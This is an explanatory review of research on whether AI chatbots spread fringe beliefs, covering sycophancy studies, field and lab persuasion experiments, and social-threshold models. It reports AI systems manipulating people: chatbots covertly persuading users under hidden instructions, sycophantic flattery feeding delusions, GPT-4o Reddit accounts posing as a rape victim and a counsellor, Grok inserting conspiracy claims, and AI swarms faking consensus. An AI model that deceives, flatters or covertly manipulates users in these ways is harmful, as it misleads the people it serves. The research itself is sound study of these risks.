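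That study probably understates what a determined persuader could achieve, because the website prompted participants early in each conversation to question the chatbot's claims. For example, it offered them a ready-made reply that began by telling the chatbot it was wrong. The study also had no comparison group, since everyone talked to a chatbot. Neither study had a chatbot argue for a fringe belief week after week, as a friend who held that belief might.

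In Ibrahim's study, the chatbots had a clearer effect on how people saw their friends. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They also rated their social lives slightly less satisfying than users of the neutral chatbot did (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people.

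In a separate experiment by the same team, people who had discussed a problem with a sycophantic chatbot were more likely to feel that they had talked about it enough. If the same is true of fringe beliefs, someone who thinks the moon landings were faked, and feels they have discussed it enough with a chatbot, would hear fewer objections from friends but would also pass the belief on to fewer of them.

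People may well seek out sycophantic chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 55% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Cheng's team, reports that people trusted a sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to return to it.

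### Documented delusions

Some people have developed extraordinary beliefs during long exchanges with a chatbot. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. Another man, Allan Brooks, became convinced he had made a fundamental discovery in mathematics. Both men came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but their delusions continued to worsen.

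The Human Line Project, a group that documents such episodes, had recorded almost 300 when Chandra and colleagues wrote their paper. That number doesn't show how common the episodes are, because nobody has counted the people who had similar conversations and came to no harm. The cases also don't show what would have happened without a chatbot, since people also develop delusions on their own.

They do suggest that a person can adopt an outlandish belief without knowing any person who holds it. But unlike the belief that the moon landings were staged, the belief that one has made a great discovery is mainly about the believer, so other people have little reason to adopt it. Someone who cuts ties with his family also loses the people most likely to listen.

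### Does a chatbot count as another person?

A second friend who believes a claim makes it more credible because that friend has presumably considered it separately. There is much less reason to assume this of chatbots. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* that developers can easily build several AI agents on the same data, so agreement among them need not make a claim more likely to be true.

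It is unclear whether people take agreement among several agents as a sign of reliability. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes an experiment in which people treated AI as a search tool and did not take agreement this way. But in Song's experiment, with 94 people, several agents shifted opinions more than one did, and participants felt pressure to fit in with them. Results from experiments with robots are also mixed. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites one in which people conformed to a group of robots and another in which they did not.

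In *From People to Prompts* (2026), Geoff Tomaino and a co-author had people discuss matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that took the opposite view. Some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. People in the pilot studies thought AI was hard to persuade, often because they believed that it had no real opinions or that its position was fixed in advance, so they saw little point in arguing.

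This result suggests that a chatbot is a good persuader but a poor substitute for a second friend. A friend's conversion is informative because the friend could have rejected the claim. If people think a chatbot's position was fixed in advance, they shouldn't take its agreement as evidence that anyone has been convinced.

Tomaino's effect may also be limited to questions that people don't care much about, because people who hold a strong view about a conspiracy theory may defend it against anyone. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that debunking worked whether or not people recognised their partner as AI. Researchers who tested ChatGPT write in Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* that they found little evidence that its persuasiveness depended on people knowing the source was an AI.

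The way a chatbot talks also affects how far people trust it. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment with 477 people in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar had a chatbot give false health information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. A warning icon made no difference, but people who clicked a button to check the claim trusted the chatbot less. Each participant sent only one prompt, so this trust did not depend on a long relationship.

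One friendly voice can therefore make a claim more credible, and repetition may add to this by making the claim familiar. But legitimacy depends on what other people will think. Suppose someone has 20 friends and would say that the moon landings were staged only if a quarter of them, or five friends, agreed. Even if they counted the chatbot as a twenty-first friend, four believers and the chatbot would make up only 24%, so they would still need a fifth believer, even if they talked to the chatbot every day.

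A chatbot might instead make people care less about ridicule. In Ibrahim's study, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. Someone who feels understood by a chatbot may worry less about how colleagues react. This is a guess, because nobody in the study had to voice an unpopular opinion.

Neither these experiments nor the single-conversation experiments on conspiracy theories measured whether talking to an AI changed anyone's social threshold. They measured belief, confidence, trust, or where people would go for advice. A higher belief rating doesn't show whether the threshold fell. Someone whose rating rises from 55 to 69 after talking to a chatbot may now need one believing friend instead of two to become convinced, or may still need both.

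## How much persuasion happens when people use chatbots in ordinary life?

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers paid people to discuss a chosen subject with a chatbot. In ordinary life, nobody arranges such conversations, and most people who ask a chatbot to plan a holiday or fix a spreadsheet never mention the moon landings. How much chatbots change what people believe therefore depends on how often a subject comes up, as well as on how persuasive the chatbots are when it does.

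### Eight weeks of covert argument

Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla measured both in a field experiment, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). They built a chatbot service with the usual commercial features, such as web search and voice, and emailed invitations to nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. People who already used another chatbot could import their preferences. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to use the service for everyday tasks, such as planning trips, so that they would get used to it and come to trust it.

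They then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group of 1,422 used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the person's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whether or not they work. It was told to do this only when there was a natural opening, in a sentence or two, and at most once per conversation. The other 1,738 people used the same chatbot without these instructions. The researchers assigned 632 of them to have a single conversation, as part of the final survey, in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds about basic income. Nearly a fifth of the 632 did not take that survey.

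The researchers chose basic income because it should have been an easy topic. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it is relevant to any conversation about jobs, money or automation. But after five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned it to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and a list of suggested conversation topics to the home page. By the end, the share had risen to 60%. The other 40% never encountered the subject, even though the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week.

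The table shows how far people moved towards the chatbot's side, with 95% confidence intervals (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) in brackets. The last column treats support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote.

| | Shift in opinion (standard deviations) | Shift in "votes" (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) |
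| One open conversation | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

This tenfold gap exists only partly because some people never saw the argument. With the hidden instructions, the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued the intended side was 51 percentage points higher. If these additional people had moved as far as people did after an open conversation, the group's average would have shifted by about 0.18 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues estimated that the people the chatbot reached moved by only 0.068 standard deviations (0.000 to 0.136), about a fifth as far as people did after an open conversation. Lack of exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about two, and the covert argument's smaller effect on the people it reached accounts for a factor of about five.

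The covert argument was shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences naming basic income, against 212 in the open conversation. Its effect also had more time to fade. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but a covert mention might have been weeks old. The covert effect was 0.099 among people whose conversations had offered an opening within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the previous week. People's own habits determined who fell into these groups, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with a small effect that mostly wears off within days.

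Repetition did not make up for this. The third of participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for persuasion went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but their views shifted no more. Weekly surveys also showed no sign of an effect building up. The effects of a few passing remarks don't seem to accumulate, though this doesn't rule out an effect from a year of long conversations.

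A side experiment on the same service suggests that a chatbot with a hidden aim can still persuade people once they are discussing the subject. Before the main study, the researchers randomly gave the chatbot one of two hidden instructions for whenever social media came up: argue that it is good for mental health, or give a balanced account. They then paid participants to discuss social media with it. Compared with the balanced version, the one-sided chatbot moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations (0.10 to 0.24). The effect was 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after nine, too small by then to distinguish from zero.

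The main study's topic suited covert persuasion and payment kept people talking, which made persuasion easier than it would usually be. But other features made it harder. Participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, and the researchers kept the chatbot's instructions mild to avoid suspicion. They also changed only those instructions, whereas a company could train a model to be more persuasive.

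The result is even harder to apply to fringe beliefs. Politicians from Donald Trump to Bernie Sanders have endorsed ideas similar to basic income, so agreeing with it carries little social risk. A chatbot also has fewer natural openings to discuss the moon landings than household budgets, which should make the effect smaller. But the chatbot in this study always argued against the user's view, whereas someone who talks to a chatbot about a fringe belief may already be drawn to that belief.

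The experiment was also too small to rule out effects that matter in threshold models. In the earlier example, permanently convincing 0.4% of people was enough to tip a population. The interval for votes runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7, so it includes both no effect and effects well above that level.

### Getting people to answer

*Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (Watson, 2026), a CBS News report, describes a growing number of candidates who used chatbots to hold text conversations with voters in the 2026 American midterm elections. One was Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who called himself "personally pretty against AI". According to NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a person usually writes and sends the campaign's first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies.

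Few voters respond when political campaigns contact them through chatbots. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a CBS report on one campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters responded, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Before a state Supreme Court election in Wisconsin, a group supporting one candidate sent texts from a "virtual assistant" to more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that over 10,000 had responded, or about 0.9%.

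Marty Santalucia, whose firm sells such chatbots, gave NPR a higher figure of 5% to 10%. But he also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. Both could be true if most voters received several texts, or if he didn't count a one-word reply as a conversation.

Adverts are no better at getting people to talk to a chatbot. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) showed people on Meta's platforms an advert offering $1 to talk to a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 wrote at least two messages, again about 0.9%.

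The team had earlier compared chatbots with ordinary campaign material in two experiments with more than 10,000 people. In one, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for lower college fees for undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points remained a month later. It made no difference whether the chatbot said it was human or AI. In the other, a newer chatbot did no better than campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds. Which method was the better choice therefore depended on the cost of reaching people.

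| Method | Cost of one view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, with paid survey participants | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbots look cheaper because of the assumptions in the third column. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advert's effect in a survey experiment would carry over to the real world, and used the lowest answer, 1%. For the chatbots, they assumed that the whole effect would carry over. Using the experts' median answer for the adverts, 14%, would lower their cost to about $7 per persuaded voter, far below that of any of the chatbots. The team also noticed that people who came through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than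 paid survey participants did, so the effect assumed for the chatbots is probably too high.

The other difficulty is reaching enough people. The survey panel had only about 110,000 active American users. If the response rate held, showing the Meta advert to 130 million adults would produce an estimated 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters.

These experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models and found that they moved opinion more than campaign adverts did. Better models make each conversation more persuasive without making strangers more likely to answer a text.

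### Has laboratory skill failed in the world?

Tadepalli argues that if AI is now the world's best persuader and every campaign can buy it, its effects should be visible, and they aren't. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts for the midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending and lost heavily. If the adverts had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli also finds little sign that covert foreign campaigns using ChatGPT have won over real audiences. He thinks experiments overstate AI's persuasiveness because participants volunteer their attention and treat the AI as a trusted source.

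Forethought, a research organisation, has published a similar assessment. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) puts AI's current overall persuasive ability somewhere between that of a typical person and a typical professional. AI has beaten professionals in experiments, but Linch gives more weight to how little influence it seems to have had outside them. In a later article, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch considers it reasonably likely that AI will soon become more persuasive than the best human persuaders.

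Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is easy compared with getting someone's attention. The *Science* study of 19 models had already made a similar point about its own results, calling people's willingness to sit through long political discussions a "critical bottleneck".

The midterms are poor evidence of how much chatbots persuade people in ordinary life. How well AI-made adverts work reveals little about the effect of conversations. Polls also count anyone a campaign persuaded before the pollsters called, so only a late shift could make a party beat its polls. Even a late shift would be hard to see. A campaign that texted every voter, got replies from 1% and convinced a fifth of those who replied would gain 0.2 percentage points. A polling error of four points would hide that gain, so the election would have looked much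 the same whether the chatbots persuaded many of the people who replied or none of them.

Election results are even less sensitive to changes in fringe beliefs. The share of people who think the moon landings were staged could double from 2% to 4% without changing anyone's vote.

The field experiment is much better evidence, because it compared covert and open persuasion on the same topic and with the same pool of people. It supports Tadepalli and Simon by showing that ordinary use gives a chatbot few chances to argue. It doesn't support the stronger claim that chatbots lose their ability to persuade outside the laboratory, since people in the side experiment changed their opinions once they were discussing the subject.

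A covert study on Reddit suggests that AI may be even more persuasive in ordinary life than in tests. Linch recounts that researchers in Zurich had GPT-4o post from anonymous accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum's users had not agreed to take part in a study and did not know they were debating an AI. The accounts seem to have ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile when OpenAI had contractors rate arguments it had written in the style of the same forum.

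The accounts also lied about who they were. One posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash. Linch considers the study a more realistic test than most because anyone using AI to manipulate people would presumably lie too.

The result challenges the attention argument less than it seems to, because people go to that forum to have someone argue with them, so the AI did not have to win their attention. Also, if most comments there change nobody's mind, an account could outperform 98% of users and still fail most of the time. The study is most informative about people who already have a question and are asking strangers to answer it, which describes many people who are curious about a conspiracy theory.

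### When the user raises the subject

Some voters now ask chatbots how to vote, without a campaign having to reach them by text or advert. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes one who could not decide how to vote in a mayoral primary and asked Anthropic's Claude, which recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass.

Such requests are rare. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. But a small share of conversations can involve a larger share of people. At the 0.51% rate, someone who had ten conversations a week would have two or three about elections or voting in a year, though a few enthusiasts probably account for many of these conversations. Velez and colleagues expect that people who raise politics with a chatbot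 are among the most politically engaged, whose views are usually the hardest to change.

People who raise a fringe belief with a chatbot may be easier to influence, at least towards believing it. Few people who firmly reject the idea that the moon landings were staged have reason to discuss it. People who do raise it are more likely to be wavering or to believe it already, and they can look for a chatbot that agrees with them. The simulations by Chandra and colleagues suggest that flattery is far more likely to make such people certain of a false view than to convert a sceptic.

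An average over all users could easily miss this. Suppose one user in 200 often discusses a conspiracy theory with a chatbot, and the chatbot strengthens their belief by one standard deviation and has no effect on anyone else. The average shift would be 0.005 standard deviations, about a seventh the size of an effect that the field experiment could barely detect.

A truthful chatbot could also help these users most. Debunking conversations reduced belief even among committed believers, and a believer who asks an ordinary chatbot about their theory may get a similar conversation outside a study. Whether these users end up more or less convinced therefore depends on which chatbot they choose and how easily they can get it to agree with them. The debunking experiments assigned participants a chatbot, so they don't show how that choice affects belief.

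### When the chatbot raises the subject

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations on unrelated subjects, which ranged from baseball to sinus treatments, according to Velez and colleagues. Relevant experts reject the idea of such a genocide, which is a conspiracy theory. Whether or not anyone at xAI intended it, the episode showed that a chatbot can put a fringe claim in front of people who never asked about it.

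It also showed that this is easy to notice. People who ask about baseball and get an answer about South Africa will notice, and a New York Times column mocked Grok within days. Without a record of what users believed before and afterwards, we can't tell whether Grok persuaded any of them.

In the field experiment, even mild instructions made people in the covert group 0.13 standard deviations more inclined than the comparison group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and 0.11 less willing to keep using it. They sent about as many messages as other participants during the study, but the researchers were paying them. After the open conversation, the difference in perceived persuasion was 1.55 standard deviations. An operator that wanted a larger effect would have to raise the subject more often or argue harder, and either would make the attempt easier to notice.

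An operator could also use a quieter method, leaving conversations about baseball alone and slanting answers only when someone asked about South Africa. The side experiment on social media resembles this method. Few users would have reason to be suspicious, because they had raised the topic themselves. Outsiders could still detect the slant by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers changed, and Velez and colleagues recommend audits of this kind. The slanted answers would reach far fewer people than Grok's did, but those people would be interested in the subject.

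Personal agents launched in autumn 2026 complicate this, because they can contact their users first. Campaigns are also interested in AI that initiates contact. A Republican operative told Axios to expect agents that phone voters and try to persuade them (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026).

The closest thing to a test of such agents came when Velez and colleagues added the news story and the suggested topics. Exposure rose from a third of the group to 60% in about three weeks. They estimated that reaching 60% at the earlier pace would have taken 11 weeks longer. Software that chooses what to bring up can increase how often a subject arises, even if users still decide whether to pursue it.

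But more exposure would have closed only the smaller part of the gap. If an agent had delivered the same brief remarks to every participant, and they had responded like those the chatbot did reach, the average shift would have been about 0.07 standard deviations, still only a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. To close the rest of the gap, the agent would have to draw people into a real discussion. Only 1% of people answer campaign texts, which is discouraging, but the comparison may be misleading. A personal agent may be handling its user's email and appointments, which gives the user more reason to read its messages than those from an unfamiliar campaign chatbot.

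An agent could also promote a fringe belief without anyone wanting it to. If it learned that its user enjoyed videos claiming the moon landings were staged, it might send a new one every morning, much as the researchers' service sent its news digest. It would send nothing to people who had never shown interest, so it might recruit few new believers. But it could keep existing believers interested for longer, giving each of them more chances to persuade a friend.

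## Do people persuaded by an AI pass the belief on?

A person convinced by a chatbot in private can spread the belief only by letting others know about it. Suppose a friend would convince 2 people in 100, and a chatbot raises that number to 10. If both of those 2 would have talked about the belief, but only a fifth of the 10 do, then two people pass it on in either case, and the chatbot has added eight believers without making the belief more likely to spread.

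Costello and colleagues looked for such a gap in the last of their four experiments. In it, 1,272 Americans each talked to one of four advanced models about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Before the conversation, participants wrote a post about the theory as they would for a public social media account, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to share it. Afterwards they wrote and rated another post.

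### What people said they would post

Five language models scored every post from 0 (against the theory) to 100 (for it), without knowing which kind of conversation its author had had, and the researchers used the median score. In a sample of 150 posts, the models and a human coder agreed 87% of the time on which side a post took. A post that nobody shares influences nobody, so the main measure weighted each post by its author's likelihood of sharing it:

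$$\text{weighted score} = (\text{stance} - 50) \times \frac{\text{likelihood}}{100}.$$

A post with a stance of 80 counts for 18 if its author puts their likelihood of sharing it at 60, but for only 3 if they put it at 10. The researchers also counted the people whose post favoured the theory and who put their likelihood of sharing it above 50. Both measures led to the same conclusions, and the table uses the second, simpler one.

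| Conversation | Change in share of people who would post in favour of the theory (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Debunking (all four models) | −23.9 |
| Promoting, Claude Opus 4.6 | +8.8 |
| Promoting, Grok 4 | +8.5 |
| Promoting, Gemini 3 Pro | +4 |
| Promoting, GPT-5.2 (which mostly argued against the theory) | −20.8 |

Debunking also raised the share who would post against the theory by 22.2 points. Weaker persuasion doesn't explain the difference, because the three models that followed instructions to promote the theory moved belief by about 20 points on average, whether they argued for the theory or against it.

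None of the three rises is statistically significant by itself, though those for Claude and Grok came close. But if promotion had no effect, three independent tests would give combined results this strong only about 1.5% of the time, so a small rise is more likely than none. Costello and colleagues estimate that debunking affected posts roughly three times as much as promotion did when the models complied. Their ratio for all conversations is 28, mostly because of GPT-5.2's refusals.

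Debunking lowered the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory by 24 points, so at least 24% must have been willing to do so beforehand, when they were still unsure about it. Some people are evidently willing to speak up for a theory before they believe it.

### Would they really post it?

For ethical reasons, the researchers measured intentions to share and did not ask anyone to publish a post. To justify this, they cite *Self-reported willingness to share political news articles in online surveys* (Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand, 2020), which compared survey answers about nearly 70 political headlines with how often people had shared those headlines on Twitter. The correlation was about 0.45, so headlines that more people said they would share tended to be shared more often on Twitter. But this doesn't show that a particular person who says they would share something will do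 so, or that a conversation that changes intentions also changes behaviour.

An individual's stated willingness to share something may only weakly predict whether they do. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (2025) asked people whether they would donate their social media data to researchers, then invited them to do so nine months later. The correlation between what people said and what they did was 0.28.

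The order of the questions may matter too. Mosleh and colleagues left out several of their own earlier studies because participants had rated each headline's accuracy just before saying whether they would share it, which made them think about accuracy more than they normally would. Costello's participants rated the truth of the theory just before writing their second post, so they may have been more careful than someone scrolling on a phone.

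People can also pass on a belief without posting it publicly. Someone who would never post about the moon landings might bring them up with a close friend, and the experiment did not cover such conversations. This is a serious gap, because reinforcement may depend more on close friends than on public posts.

### Why someone might believe and not say so

Spreading a falsehood can make people lose the trust of those who hear it. Altay, Hacquin and Mercier (2020), in *Why do so few people share fake news?*, showed Americans several news stories from one source, either a media outlet or an acquaintance on Facebook. Adding one false story to three true ones lowered trust in the source by 0.98 points on a seven-point scale, while adding one true story to three false ones raised it by only 0.30. When the researchers repeated this with political news from media outlets, trust fell about as much when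 the false story suited the reader's politics as when it didn't.

People seem to anticipate this. In another of the experiments, about two-thirds wanted at least $10 to share a given false story, and they asked for more if it would come from their own account than if their contacts would see it from an anonymous one. Some of this is reluctance to share news at all. When the team repeated the experiment with COVID-19 stories, 71% wanted payment to share a typical false story and 57% wanted it for a typical true one.

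People who engage with conspiracy theories can also lose social contact. Participants in *The Dual Impact of Believing and Spreading Conspiracy Theories* judged such people more harshly and were less willing to have contact with them. Someone whom an AI has fully convinced of a theory will think it is true, but may still expect listeners to think it is false.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care when sharing claims that might be false, but doubt alone can't explain their results. If participants started at about 55 on the belief scale, as in the first experiment, debunking left them at about 35 and promotion at about 75. Many people were therefore ready to post in defence of the official story while still having considerable doubts about it. Promotion left people at least as far from the midpoint on the other side, but made few of them readier to post. Doubt probably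 deters people more when a mistake would embarrass them, and wrongly dismissing a conspiracy theory embarrasses few people. Debunking also made people less willing to post in favour of a theory even when it had not reduced their belief, perhaps because they now knew what objections to expect.

People may also keep quiet about a belief because they think few others share it. Their silence makes the belief look even rarer, so more of those who hold it fall silent. Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this a spiral of silence. *Bringing Reference Groups Back* (2014) describes it in terms of an opinion threshold, the level of public support a person needs before speaking out, which can be higher than the adoption threshold. Most models of how information spreads leave this out, according to *Modeling Duelling Contagions of True and False Information* (2026).

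Established conspiracy believers may not feel alone, however. Pennycook reports in *Overconfidently Conspiratorial* that they overestimated how many other people agreed with them by more than a factor of four. Someone a chatbot has just persuaded may make a more realistic estimate, because they shared most people's doubts until recently.

### Silent believers and sudden disclosure

If persuaded people never mention the belief, it stops with them. But they may be waiting for someone else to speak first, in which case many could speak up in a short time. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used this idea to explain why revolutions surprise even their leaders. In his model, people decide which side to support in public by weighing the rewards of joining a side, which grow with its numbers, against the discomfort of misrepresenting their own views.

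Let $S$ be the share of people who openly support an unpopular view, and $x$ the strength of a person's private support for it, from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, where the two considerations count equally, a person speaks up for the view when

$$S + x > (1 - S) + (1 - x), \quad \text{or} \quad S > 1 - x.$$

Someone whose private support for a belief is 0.55 will speak once more than 45% of people have spoken. If a chatbot raises that support to 0.69, the threshold falls to 31%, though nobody can see the change. These figures only illustrate the mechanism. Kuran's $x$ is a political preference, and everyone in his model must take a side, whereas people can avoid talking about the moon landings.

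In a hypothetical office, a chatbot has privately convinced eight people that the moon landings were staged. Two of them would say so after hearing one colleague say it, and the other six would need to hear it from two, three, four, five, six and seven colleagues respectively. None of them will speak first, so a visitor would conclude that nobody there doubts the landings. When a new employee says the landings were faked, the first two agree, then the next two, and soon all eight have spoken. As with Granovetter's rioters, slightly different thresholds could have left the new employee as the only one to speak.

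Some historical cases support this. In September 1977, a CIA study judged the Shah of Iran's position to be very secure, 16 months before he fled. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) explains the 1989 collapse of Eastern Europe's communist governments in the same way. But hidden opposition surfaced in all these cases. When it stays hidden, there is no revolution to explain, so these cases can't show how often it surfaces. *When do institutions suddenly collapse?* finds that such cascades are rare but sweeping, and that their likelihood depends heavily on how much people know about what others are doing.

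The best experimental evidence is from *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020), in which Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin offered 1,600 people in the Pittsburgh area a small bonus for authorising a donation to a strongly anti-immigration organisation. They truthfully told some participants that Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area in 2016 and others that Hillary Clinton had won the county. They promised half the participants anonymity and led the rest to think that other locals might see their decision.

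| | Donated in private | Donated in public |
|---|---|---|
| Told that Clinton won | 30% | 20% |
| Told that Trump won | 31% | 33% |

News of Trump's local victory had no detectable effect on what people did in private, but it removed their reluctance to do the same in public. This is a small-scale example of the kind of disclosure Kuran described.

But this view was far from fringe. Participants guessed that between 43% and 50% of local voters shared it, depending on which result they had heard. If 2% of people think the moon landings were staged, accurate news about the belief's popularity would only show people how rare it is. And if Pennycook is right that believers greatly overestimate their numbers, such news might silence some believers who now speak freely.

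People who secretly hold a belief also have to keep holding it until someone speaks up. Suppose a chatbot convinces 0.1% of a population each month. If they all stay convinced, 1.2% are silent believers after a year. But GPT-4o's effect on political opinions shrank to about 40% of its original size within a month. If only 40% of silent believers stayed convinced from each month to the next, their share would never pass 0.17%.

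In the general population, then, silence seems more likely to stop an AI-promoted fringe belief from spreading than to let hidden support for it build up. This may not hold in close-knit groups. In the model in *How social feedback processing in the brain shapes collective opinion processes* (2020), members of a minority who interact mostly with one another get enough support to keep talking, and can even silence the majority. If an AI privately persuaded a few people in such a group, they might soon express the belief publicly.

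### Could an AI help believers speak up?

A respectable reason for holding a stigmatised view can make it safer to express. In *Justifying Dissent*, Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2023) had liberal Americans read a newspaper article in which a criminologist argued that more police officers mean less violent crime. Those who then joined a campaign against defunding the police could choose whether to post a tweet promoting the campaign. One version implied that they had read the article before joining, and the other that they had read it afterwards. Both versions linked to the article, so they differed only in whether it could serve as an excuse for joining. People were 11 percentage points more likely to agree to post the version that implied they had read the article first.

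A television clip about crime had a similar effect on conservatives' willingness to tweet in favour of deporting illegal immigrants, raising it by 17 points. In both cases, the excuse also affected the audience, making people who saw it 7 points less likely to deny the tweet's author a $1 bonus. CEPR's *Rationales and social cover* notes that the researchers never posted the tweets.

A chatbot can supply reasons for almost any belief and draft a post that phrases the belief as an innocent question. But an excuse helps only if the audience finds it credible, and Bursztyn's team warns that citing a disreputable source can backfire. Saying "I asked a chatbot" might impress people who think chatbots are neutral, but not those who know how readily chatbots flatter their users. Costello's participants had just read an average of about 2,600 words from an AI and could have used any of its arguments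 in their posts. Promotion still raised their willingness to post very little, so a lack of arguments was probably not what held most of them back.

Asking people to act may work better than giving them more arguments. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models urged British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Compared with an unrelated conversation, this raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. In the second experiment, supplying facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. Across strategies, how far the AI changed people's views had no detectable relation to how many signed.

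Costello's team told its models to argue that the theory was true, but did not tell them to get people to post about it. An AI built to encourage posting might therefore produce more than the small rise the team found. The petition result may overstate what an AI could achieve with fringe beliefs, because signing a petition for animal welfare carries little stigma and a signer's friends need never hear about it. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the extra signatures came mainly from people who had supported the cause before the conversation. If the same holds for fringe beliefs, an AI could help one spread by getting existing believers to talk about it, without converting anyone itself.

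## Can many AI accounts imitate the agreement of many people?

A real believer who speaks up gives other people one more contact who holds the belief. A campaign could instead run AI accounts that pose as several believers. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of this in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), later published in *Science*. They define an AI swarm as AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision. Older networks of automated accounts mostly repeated the same messages, which made them easier to spot.

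Schroeder and colleagues worry mainly about "synthetic consensus", in which accounts in many different communities express the same view and each seems to have reached it alone. Readers treat this as evidence, as they would the agreement of separate people. Some then repeat the claim, so real people join the fake accounts in spreading it. Schroeder and colleagues say the danger depends on conditions, such as platforms that reward engagement whatever its source, and they don't claim that it has already happened.

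### Meeting a threshold without lowering it

A chatbot that argues for a belief has to make someone more willing to accept it, but a swarm of AI accounts can pose as the other believers that person is waiting for, without making them any less cautious. Suppose someone would accept that the moon landings were staged once three of their contacts did, and one friend already does. Two convincing fake accounts would be enough, even if neither offered a good argument.

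If the share of contacts matters, the swarm has to be bigger, because each fake account also adds to the total. Someone with 20 friends and a threshold of 25% needs five believing friends. If one friend believes and $n$ fake accounts each count as much as a friend, the person adopts the belief when

$$\frac{1+n}{20+n} \ge 0.25,$$

which takes six accounts. If a stranger counts for only a tenth as much as a friend, it takes 54. AI makes 54 accounts much cheaper to run than they used to be, so partial discounting may not be much protection. But no number of accounts is enough if the person ignores strangers altogether, or realises that one operator controls them all.

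### Several sources against one

In *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media*, Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) used 39 Twitter bots to test whether several sources spread information more effectively than one. The bots passed for people at a glance and had gained about 25,000 followers, many of whom followed more than one bot. The bots introduced eight harmless hashtags, such as #getyourflushot and #HowManyPushups, and the researchers recorded which followers retweeted them.

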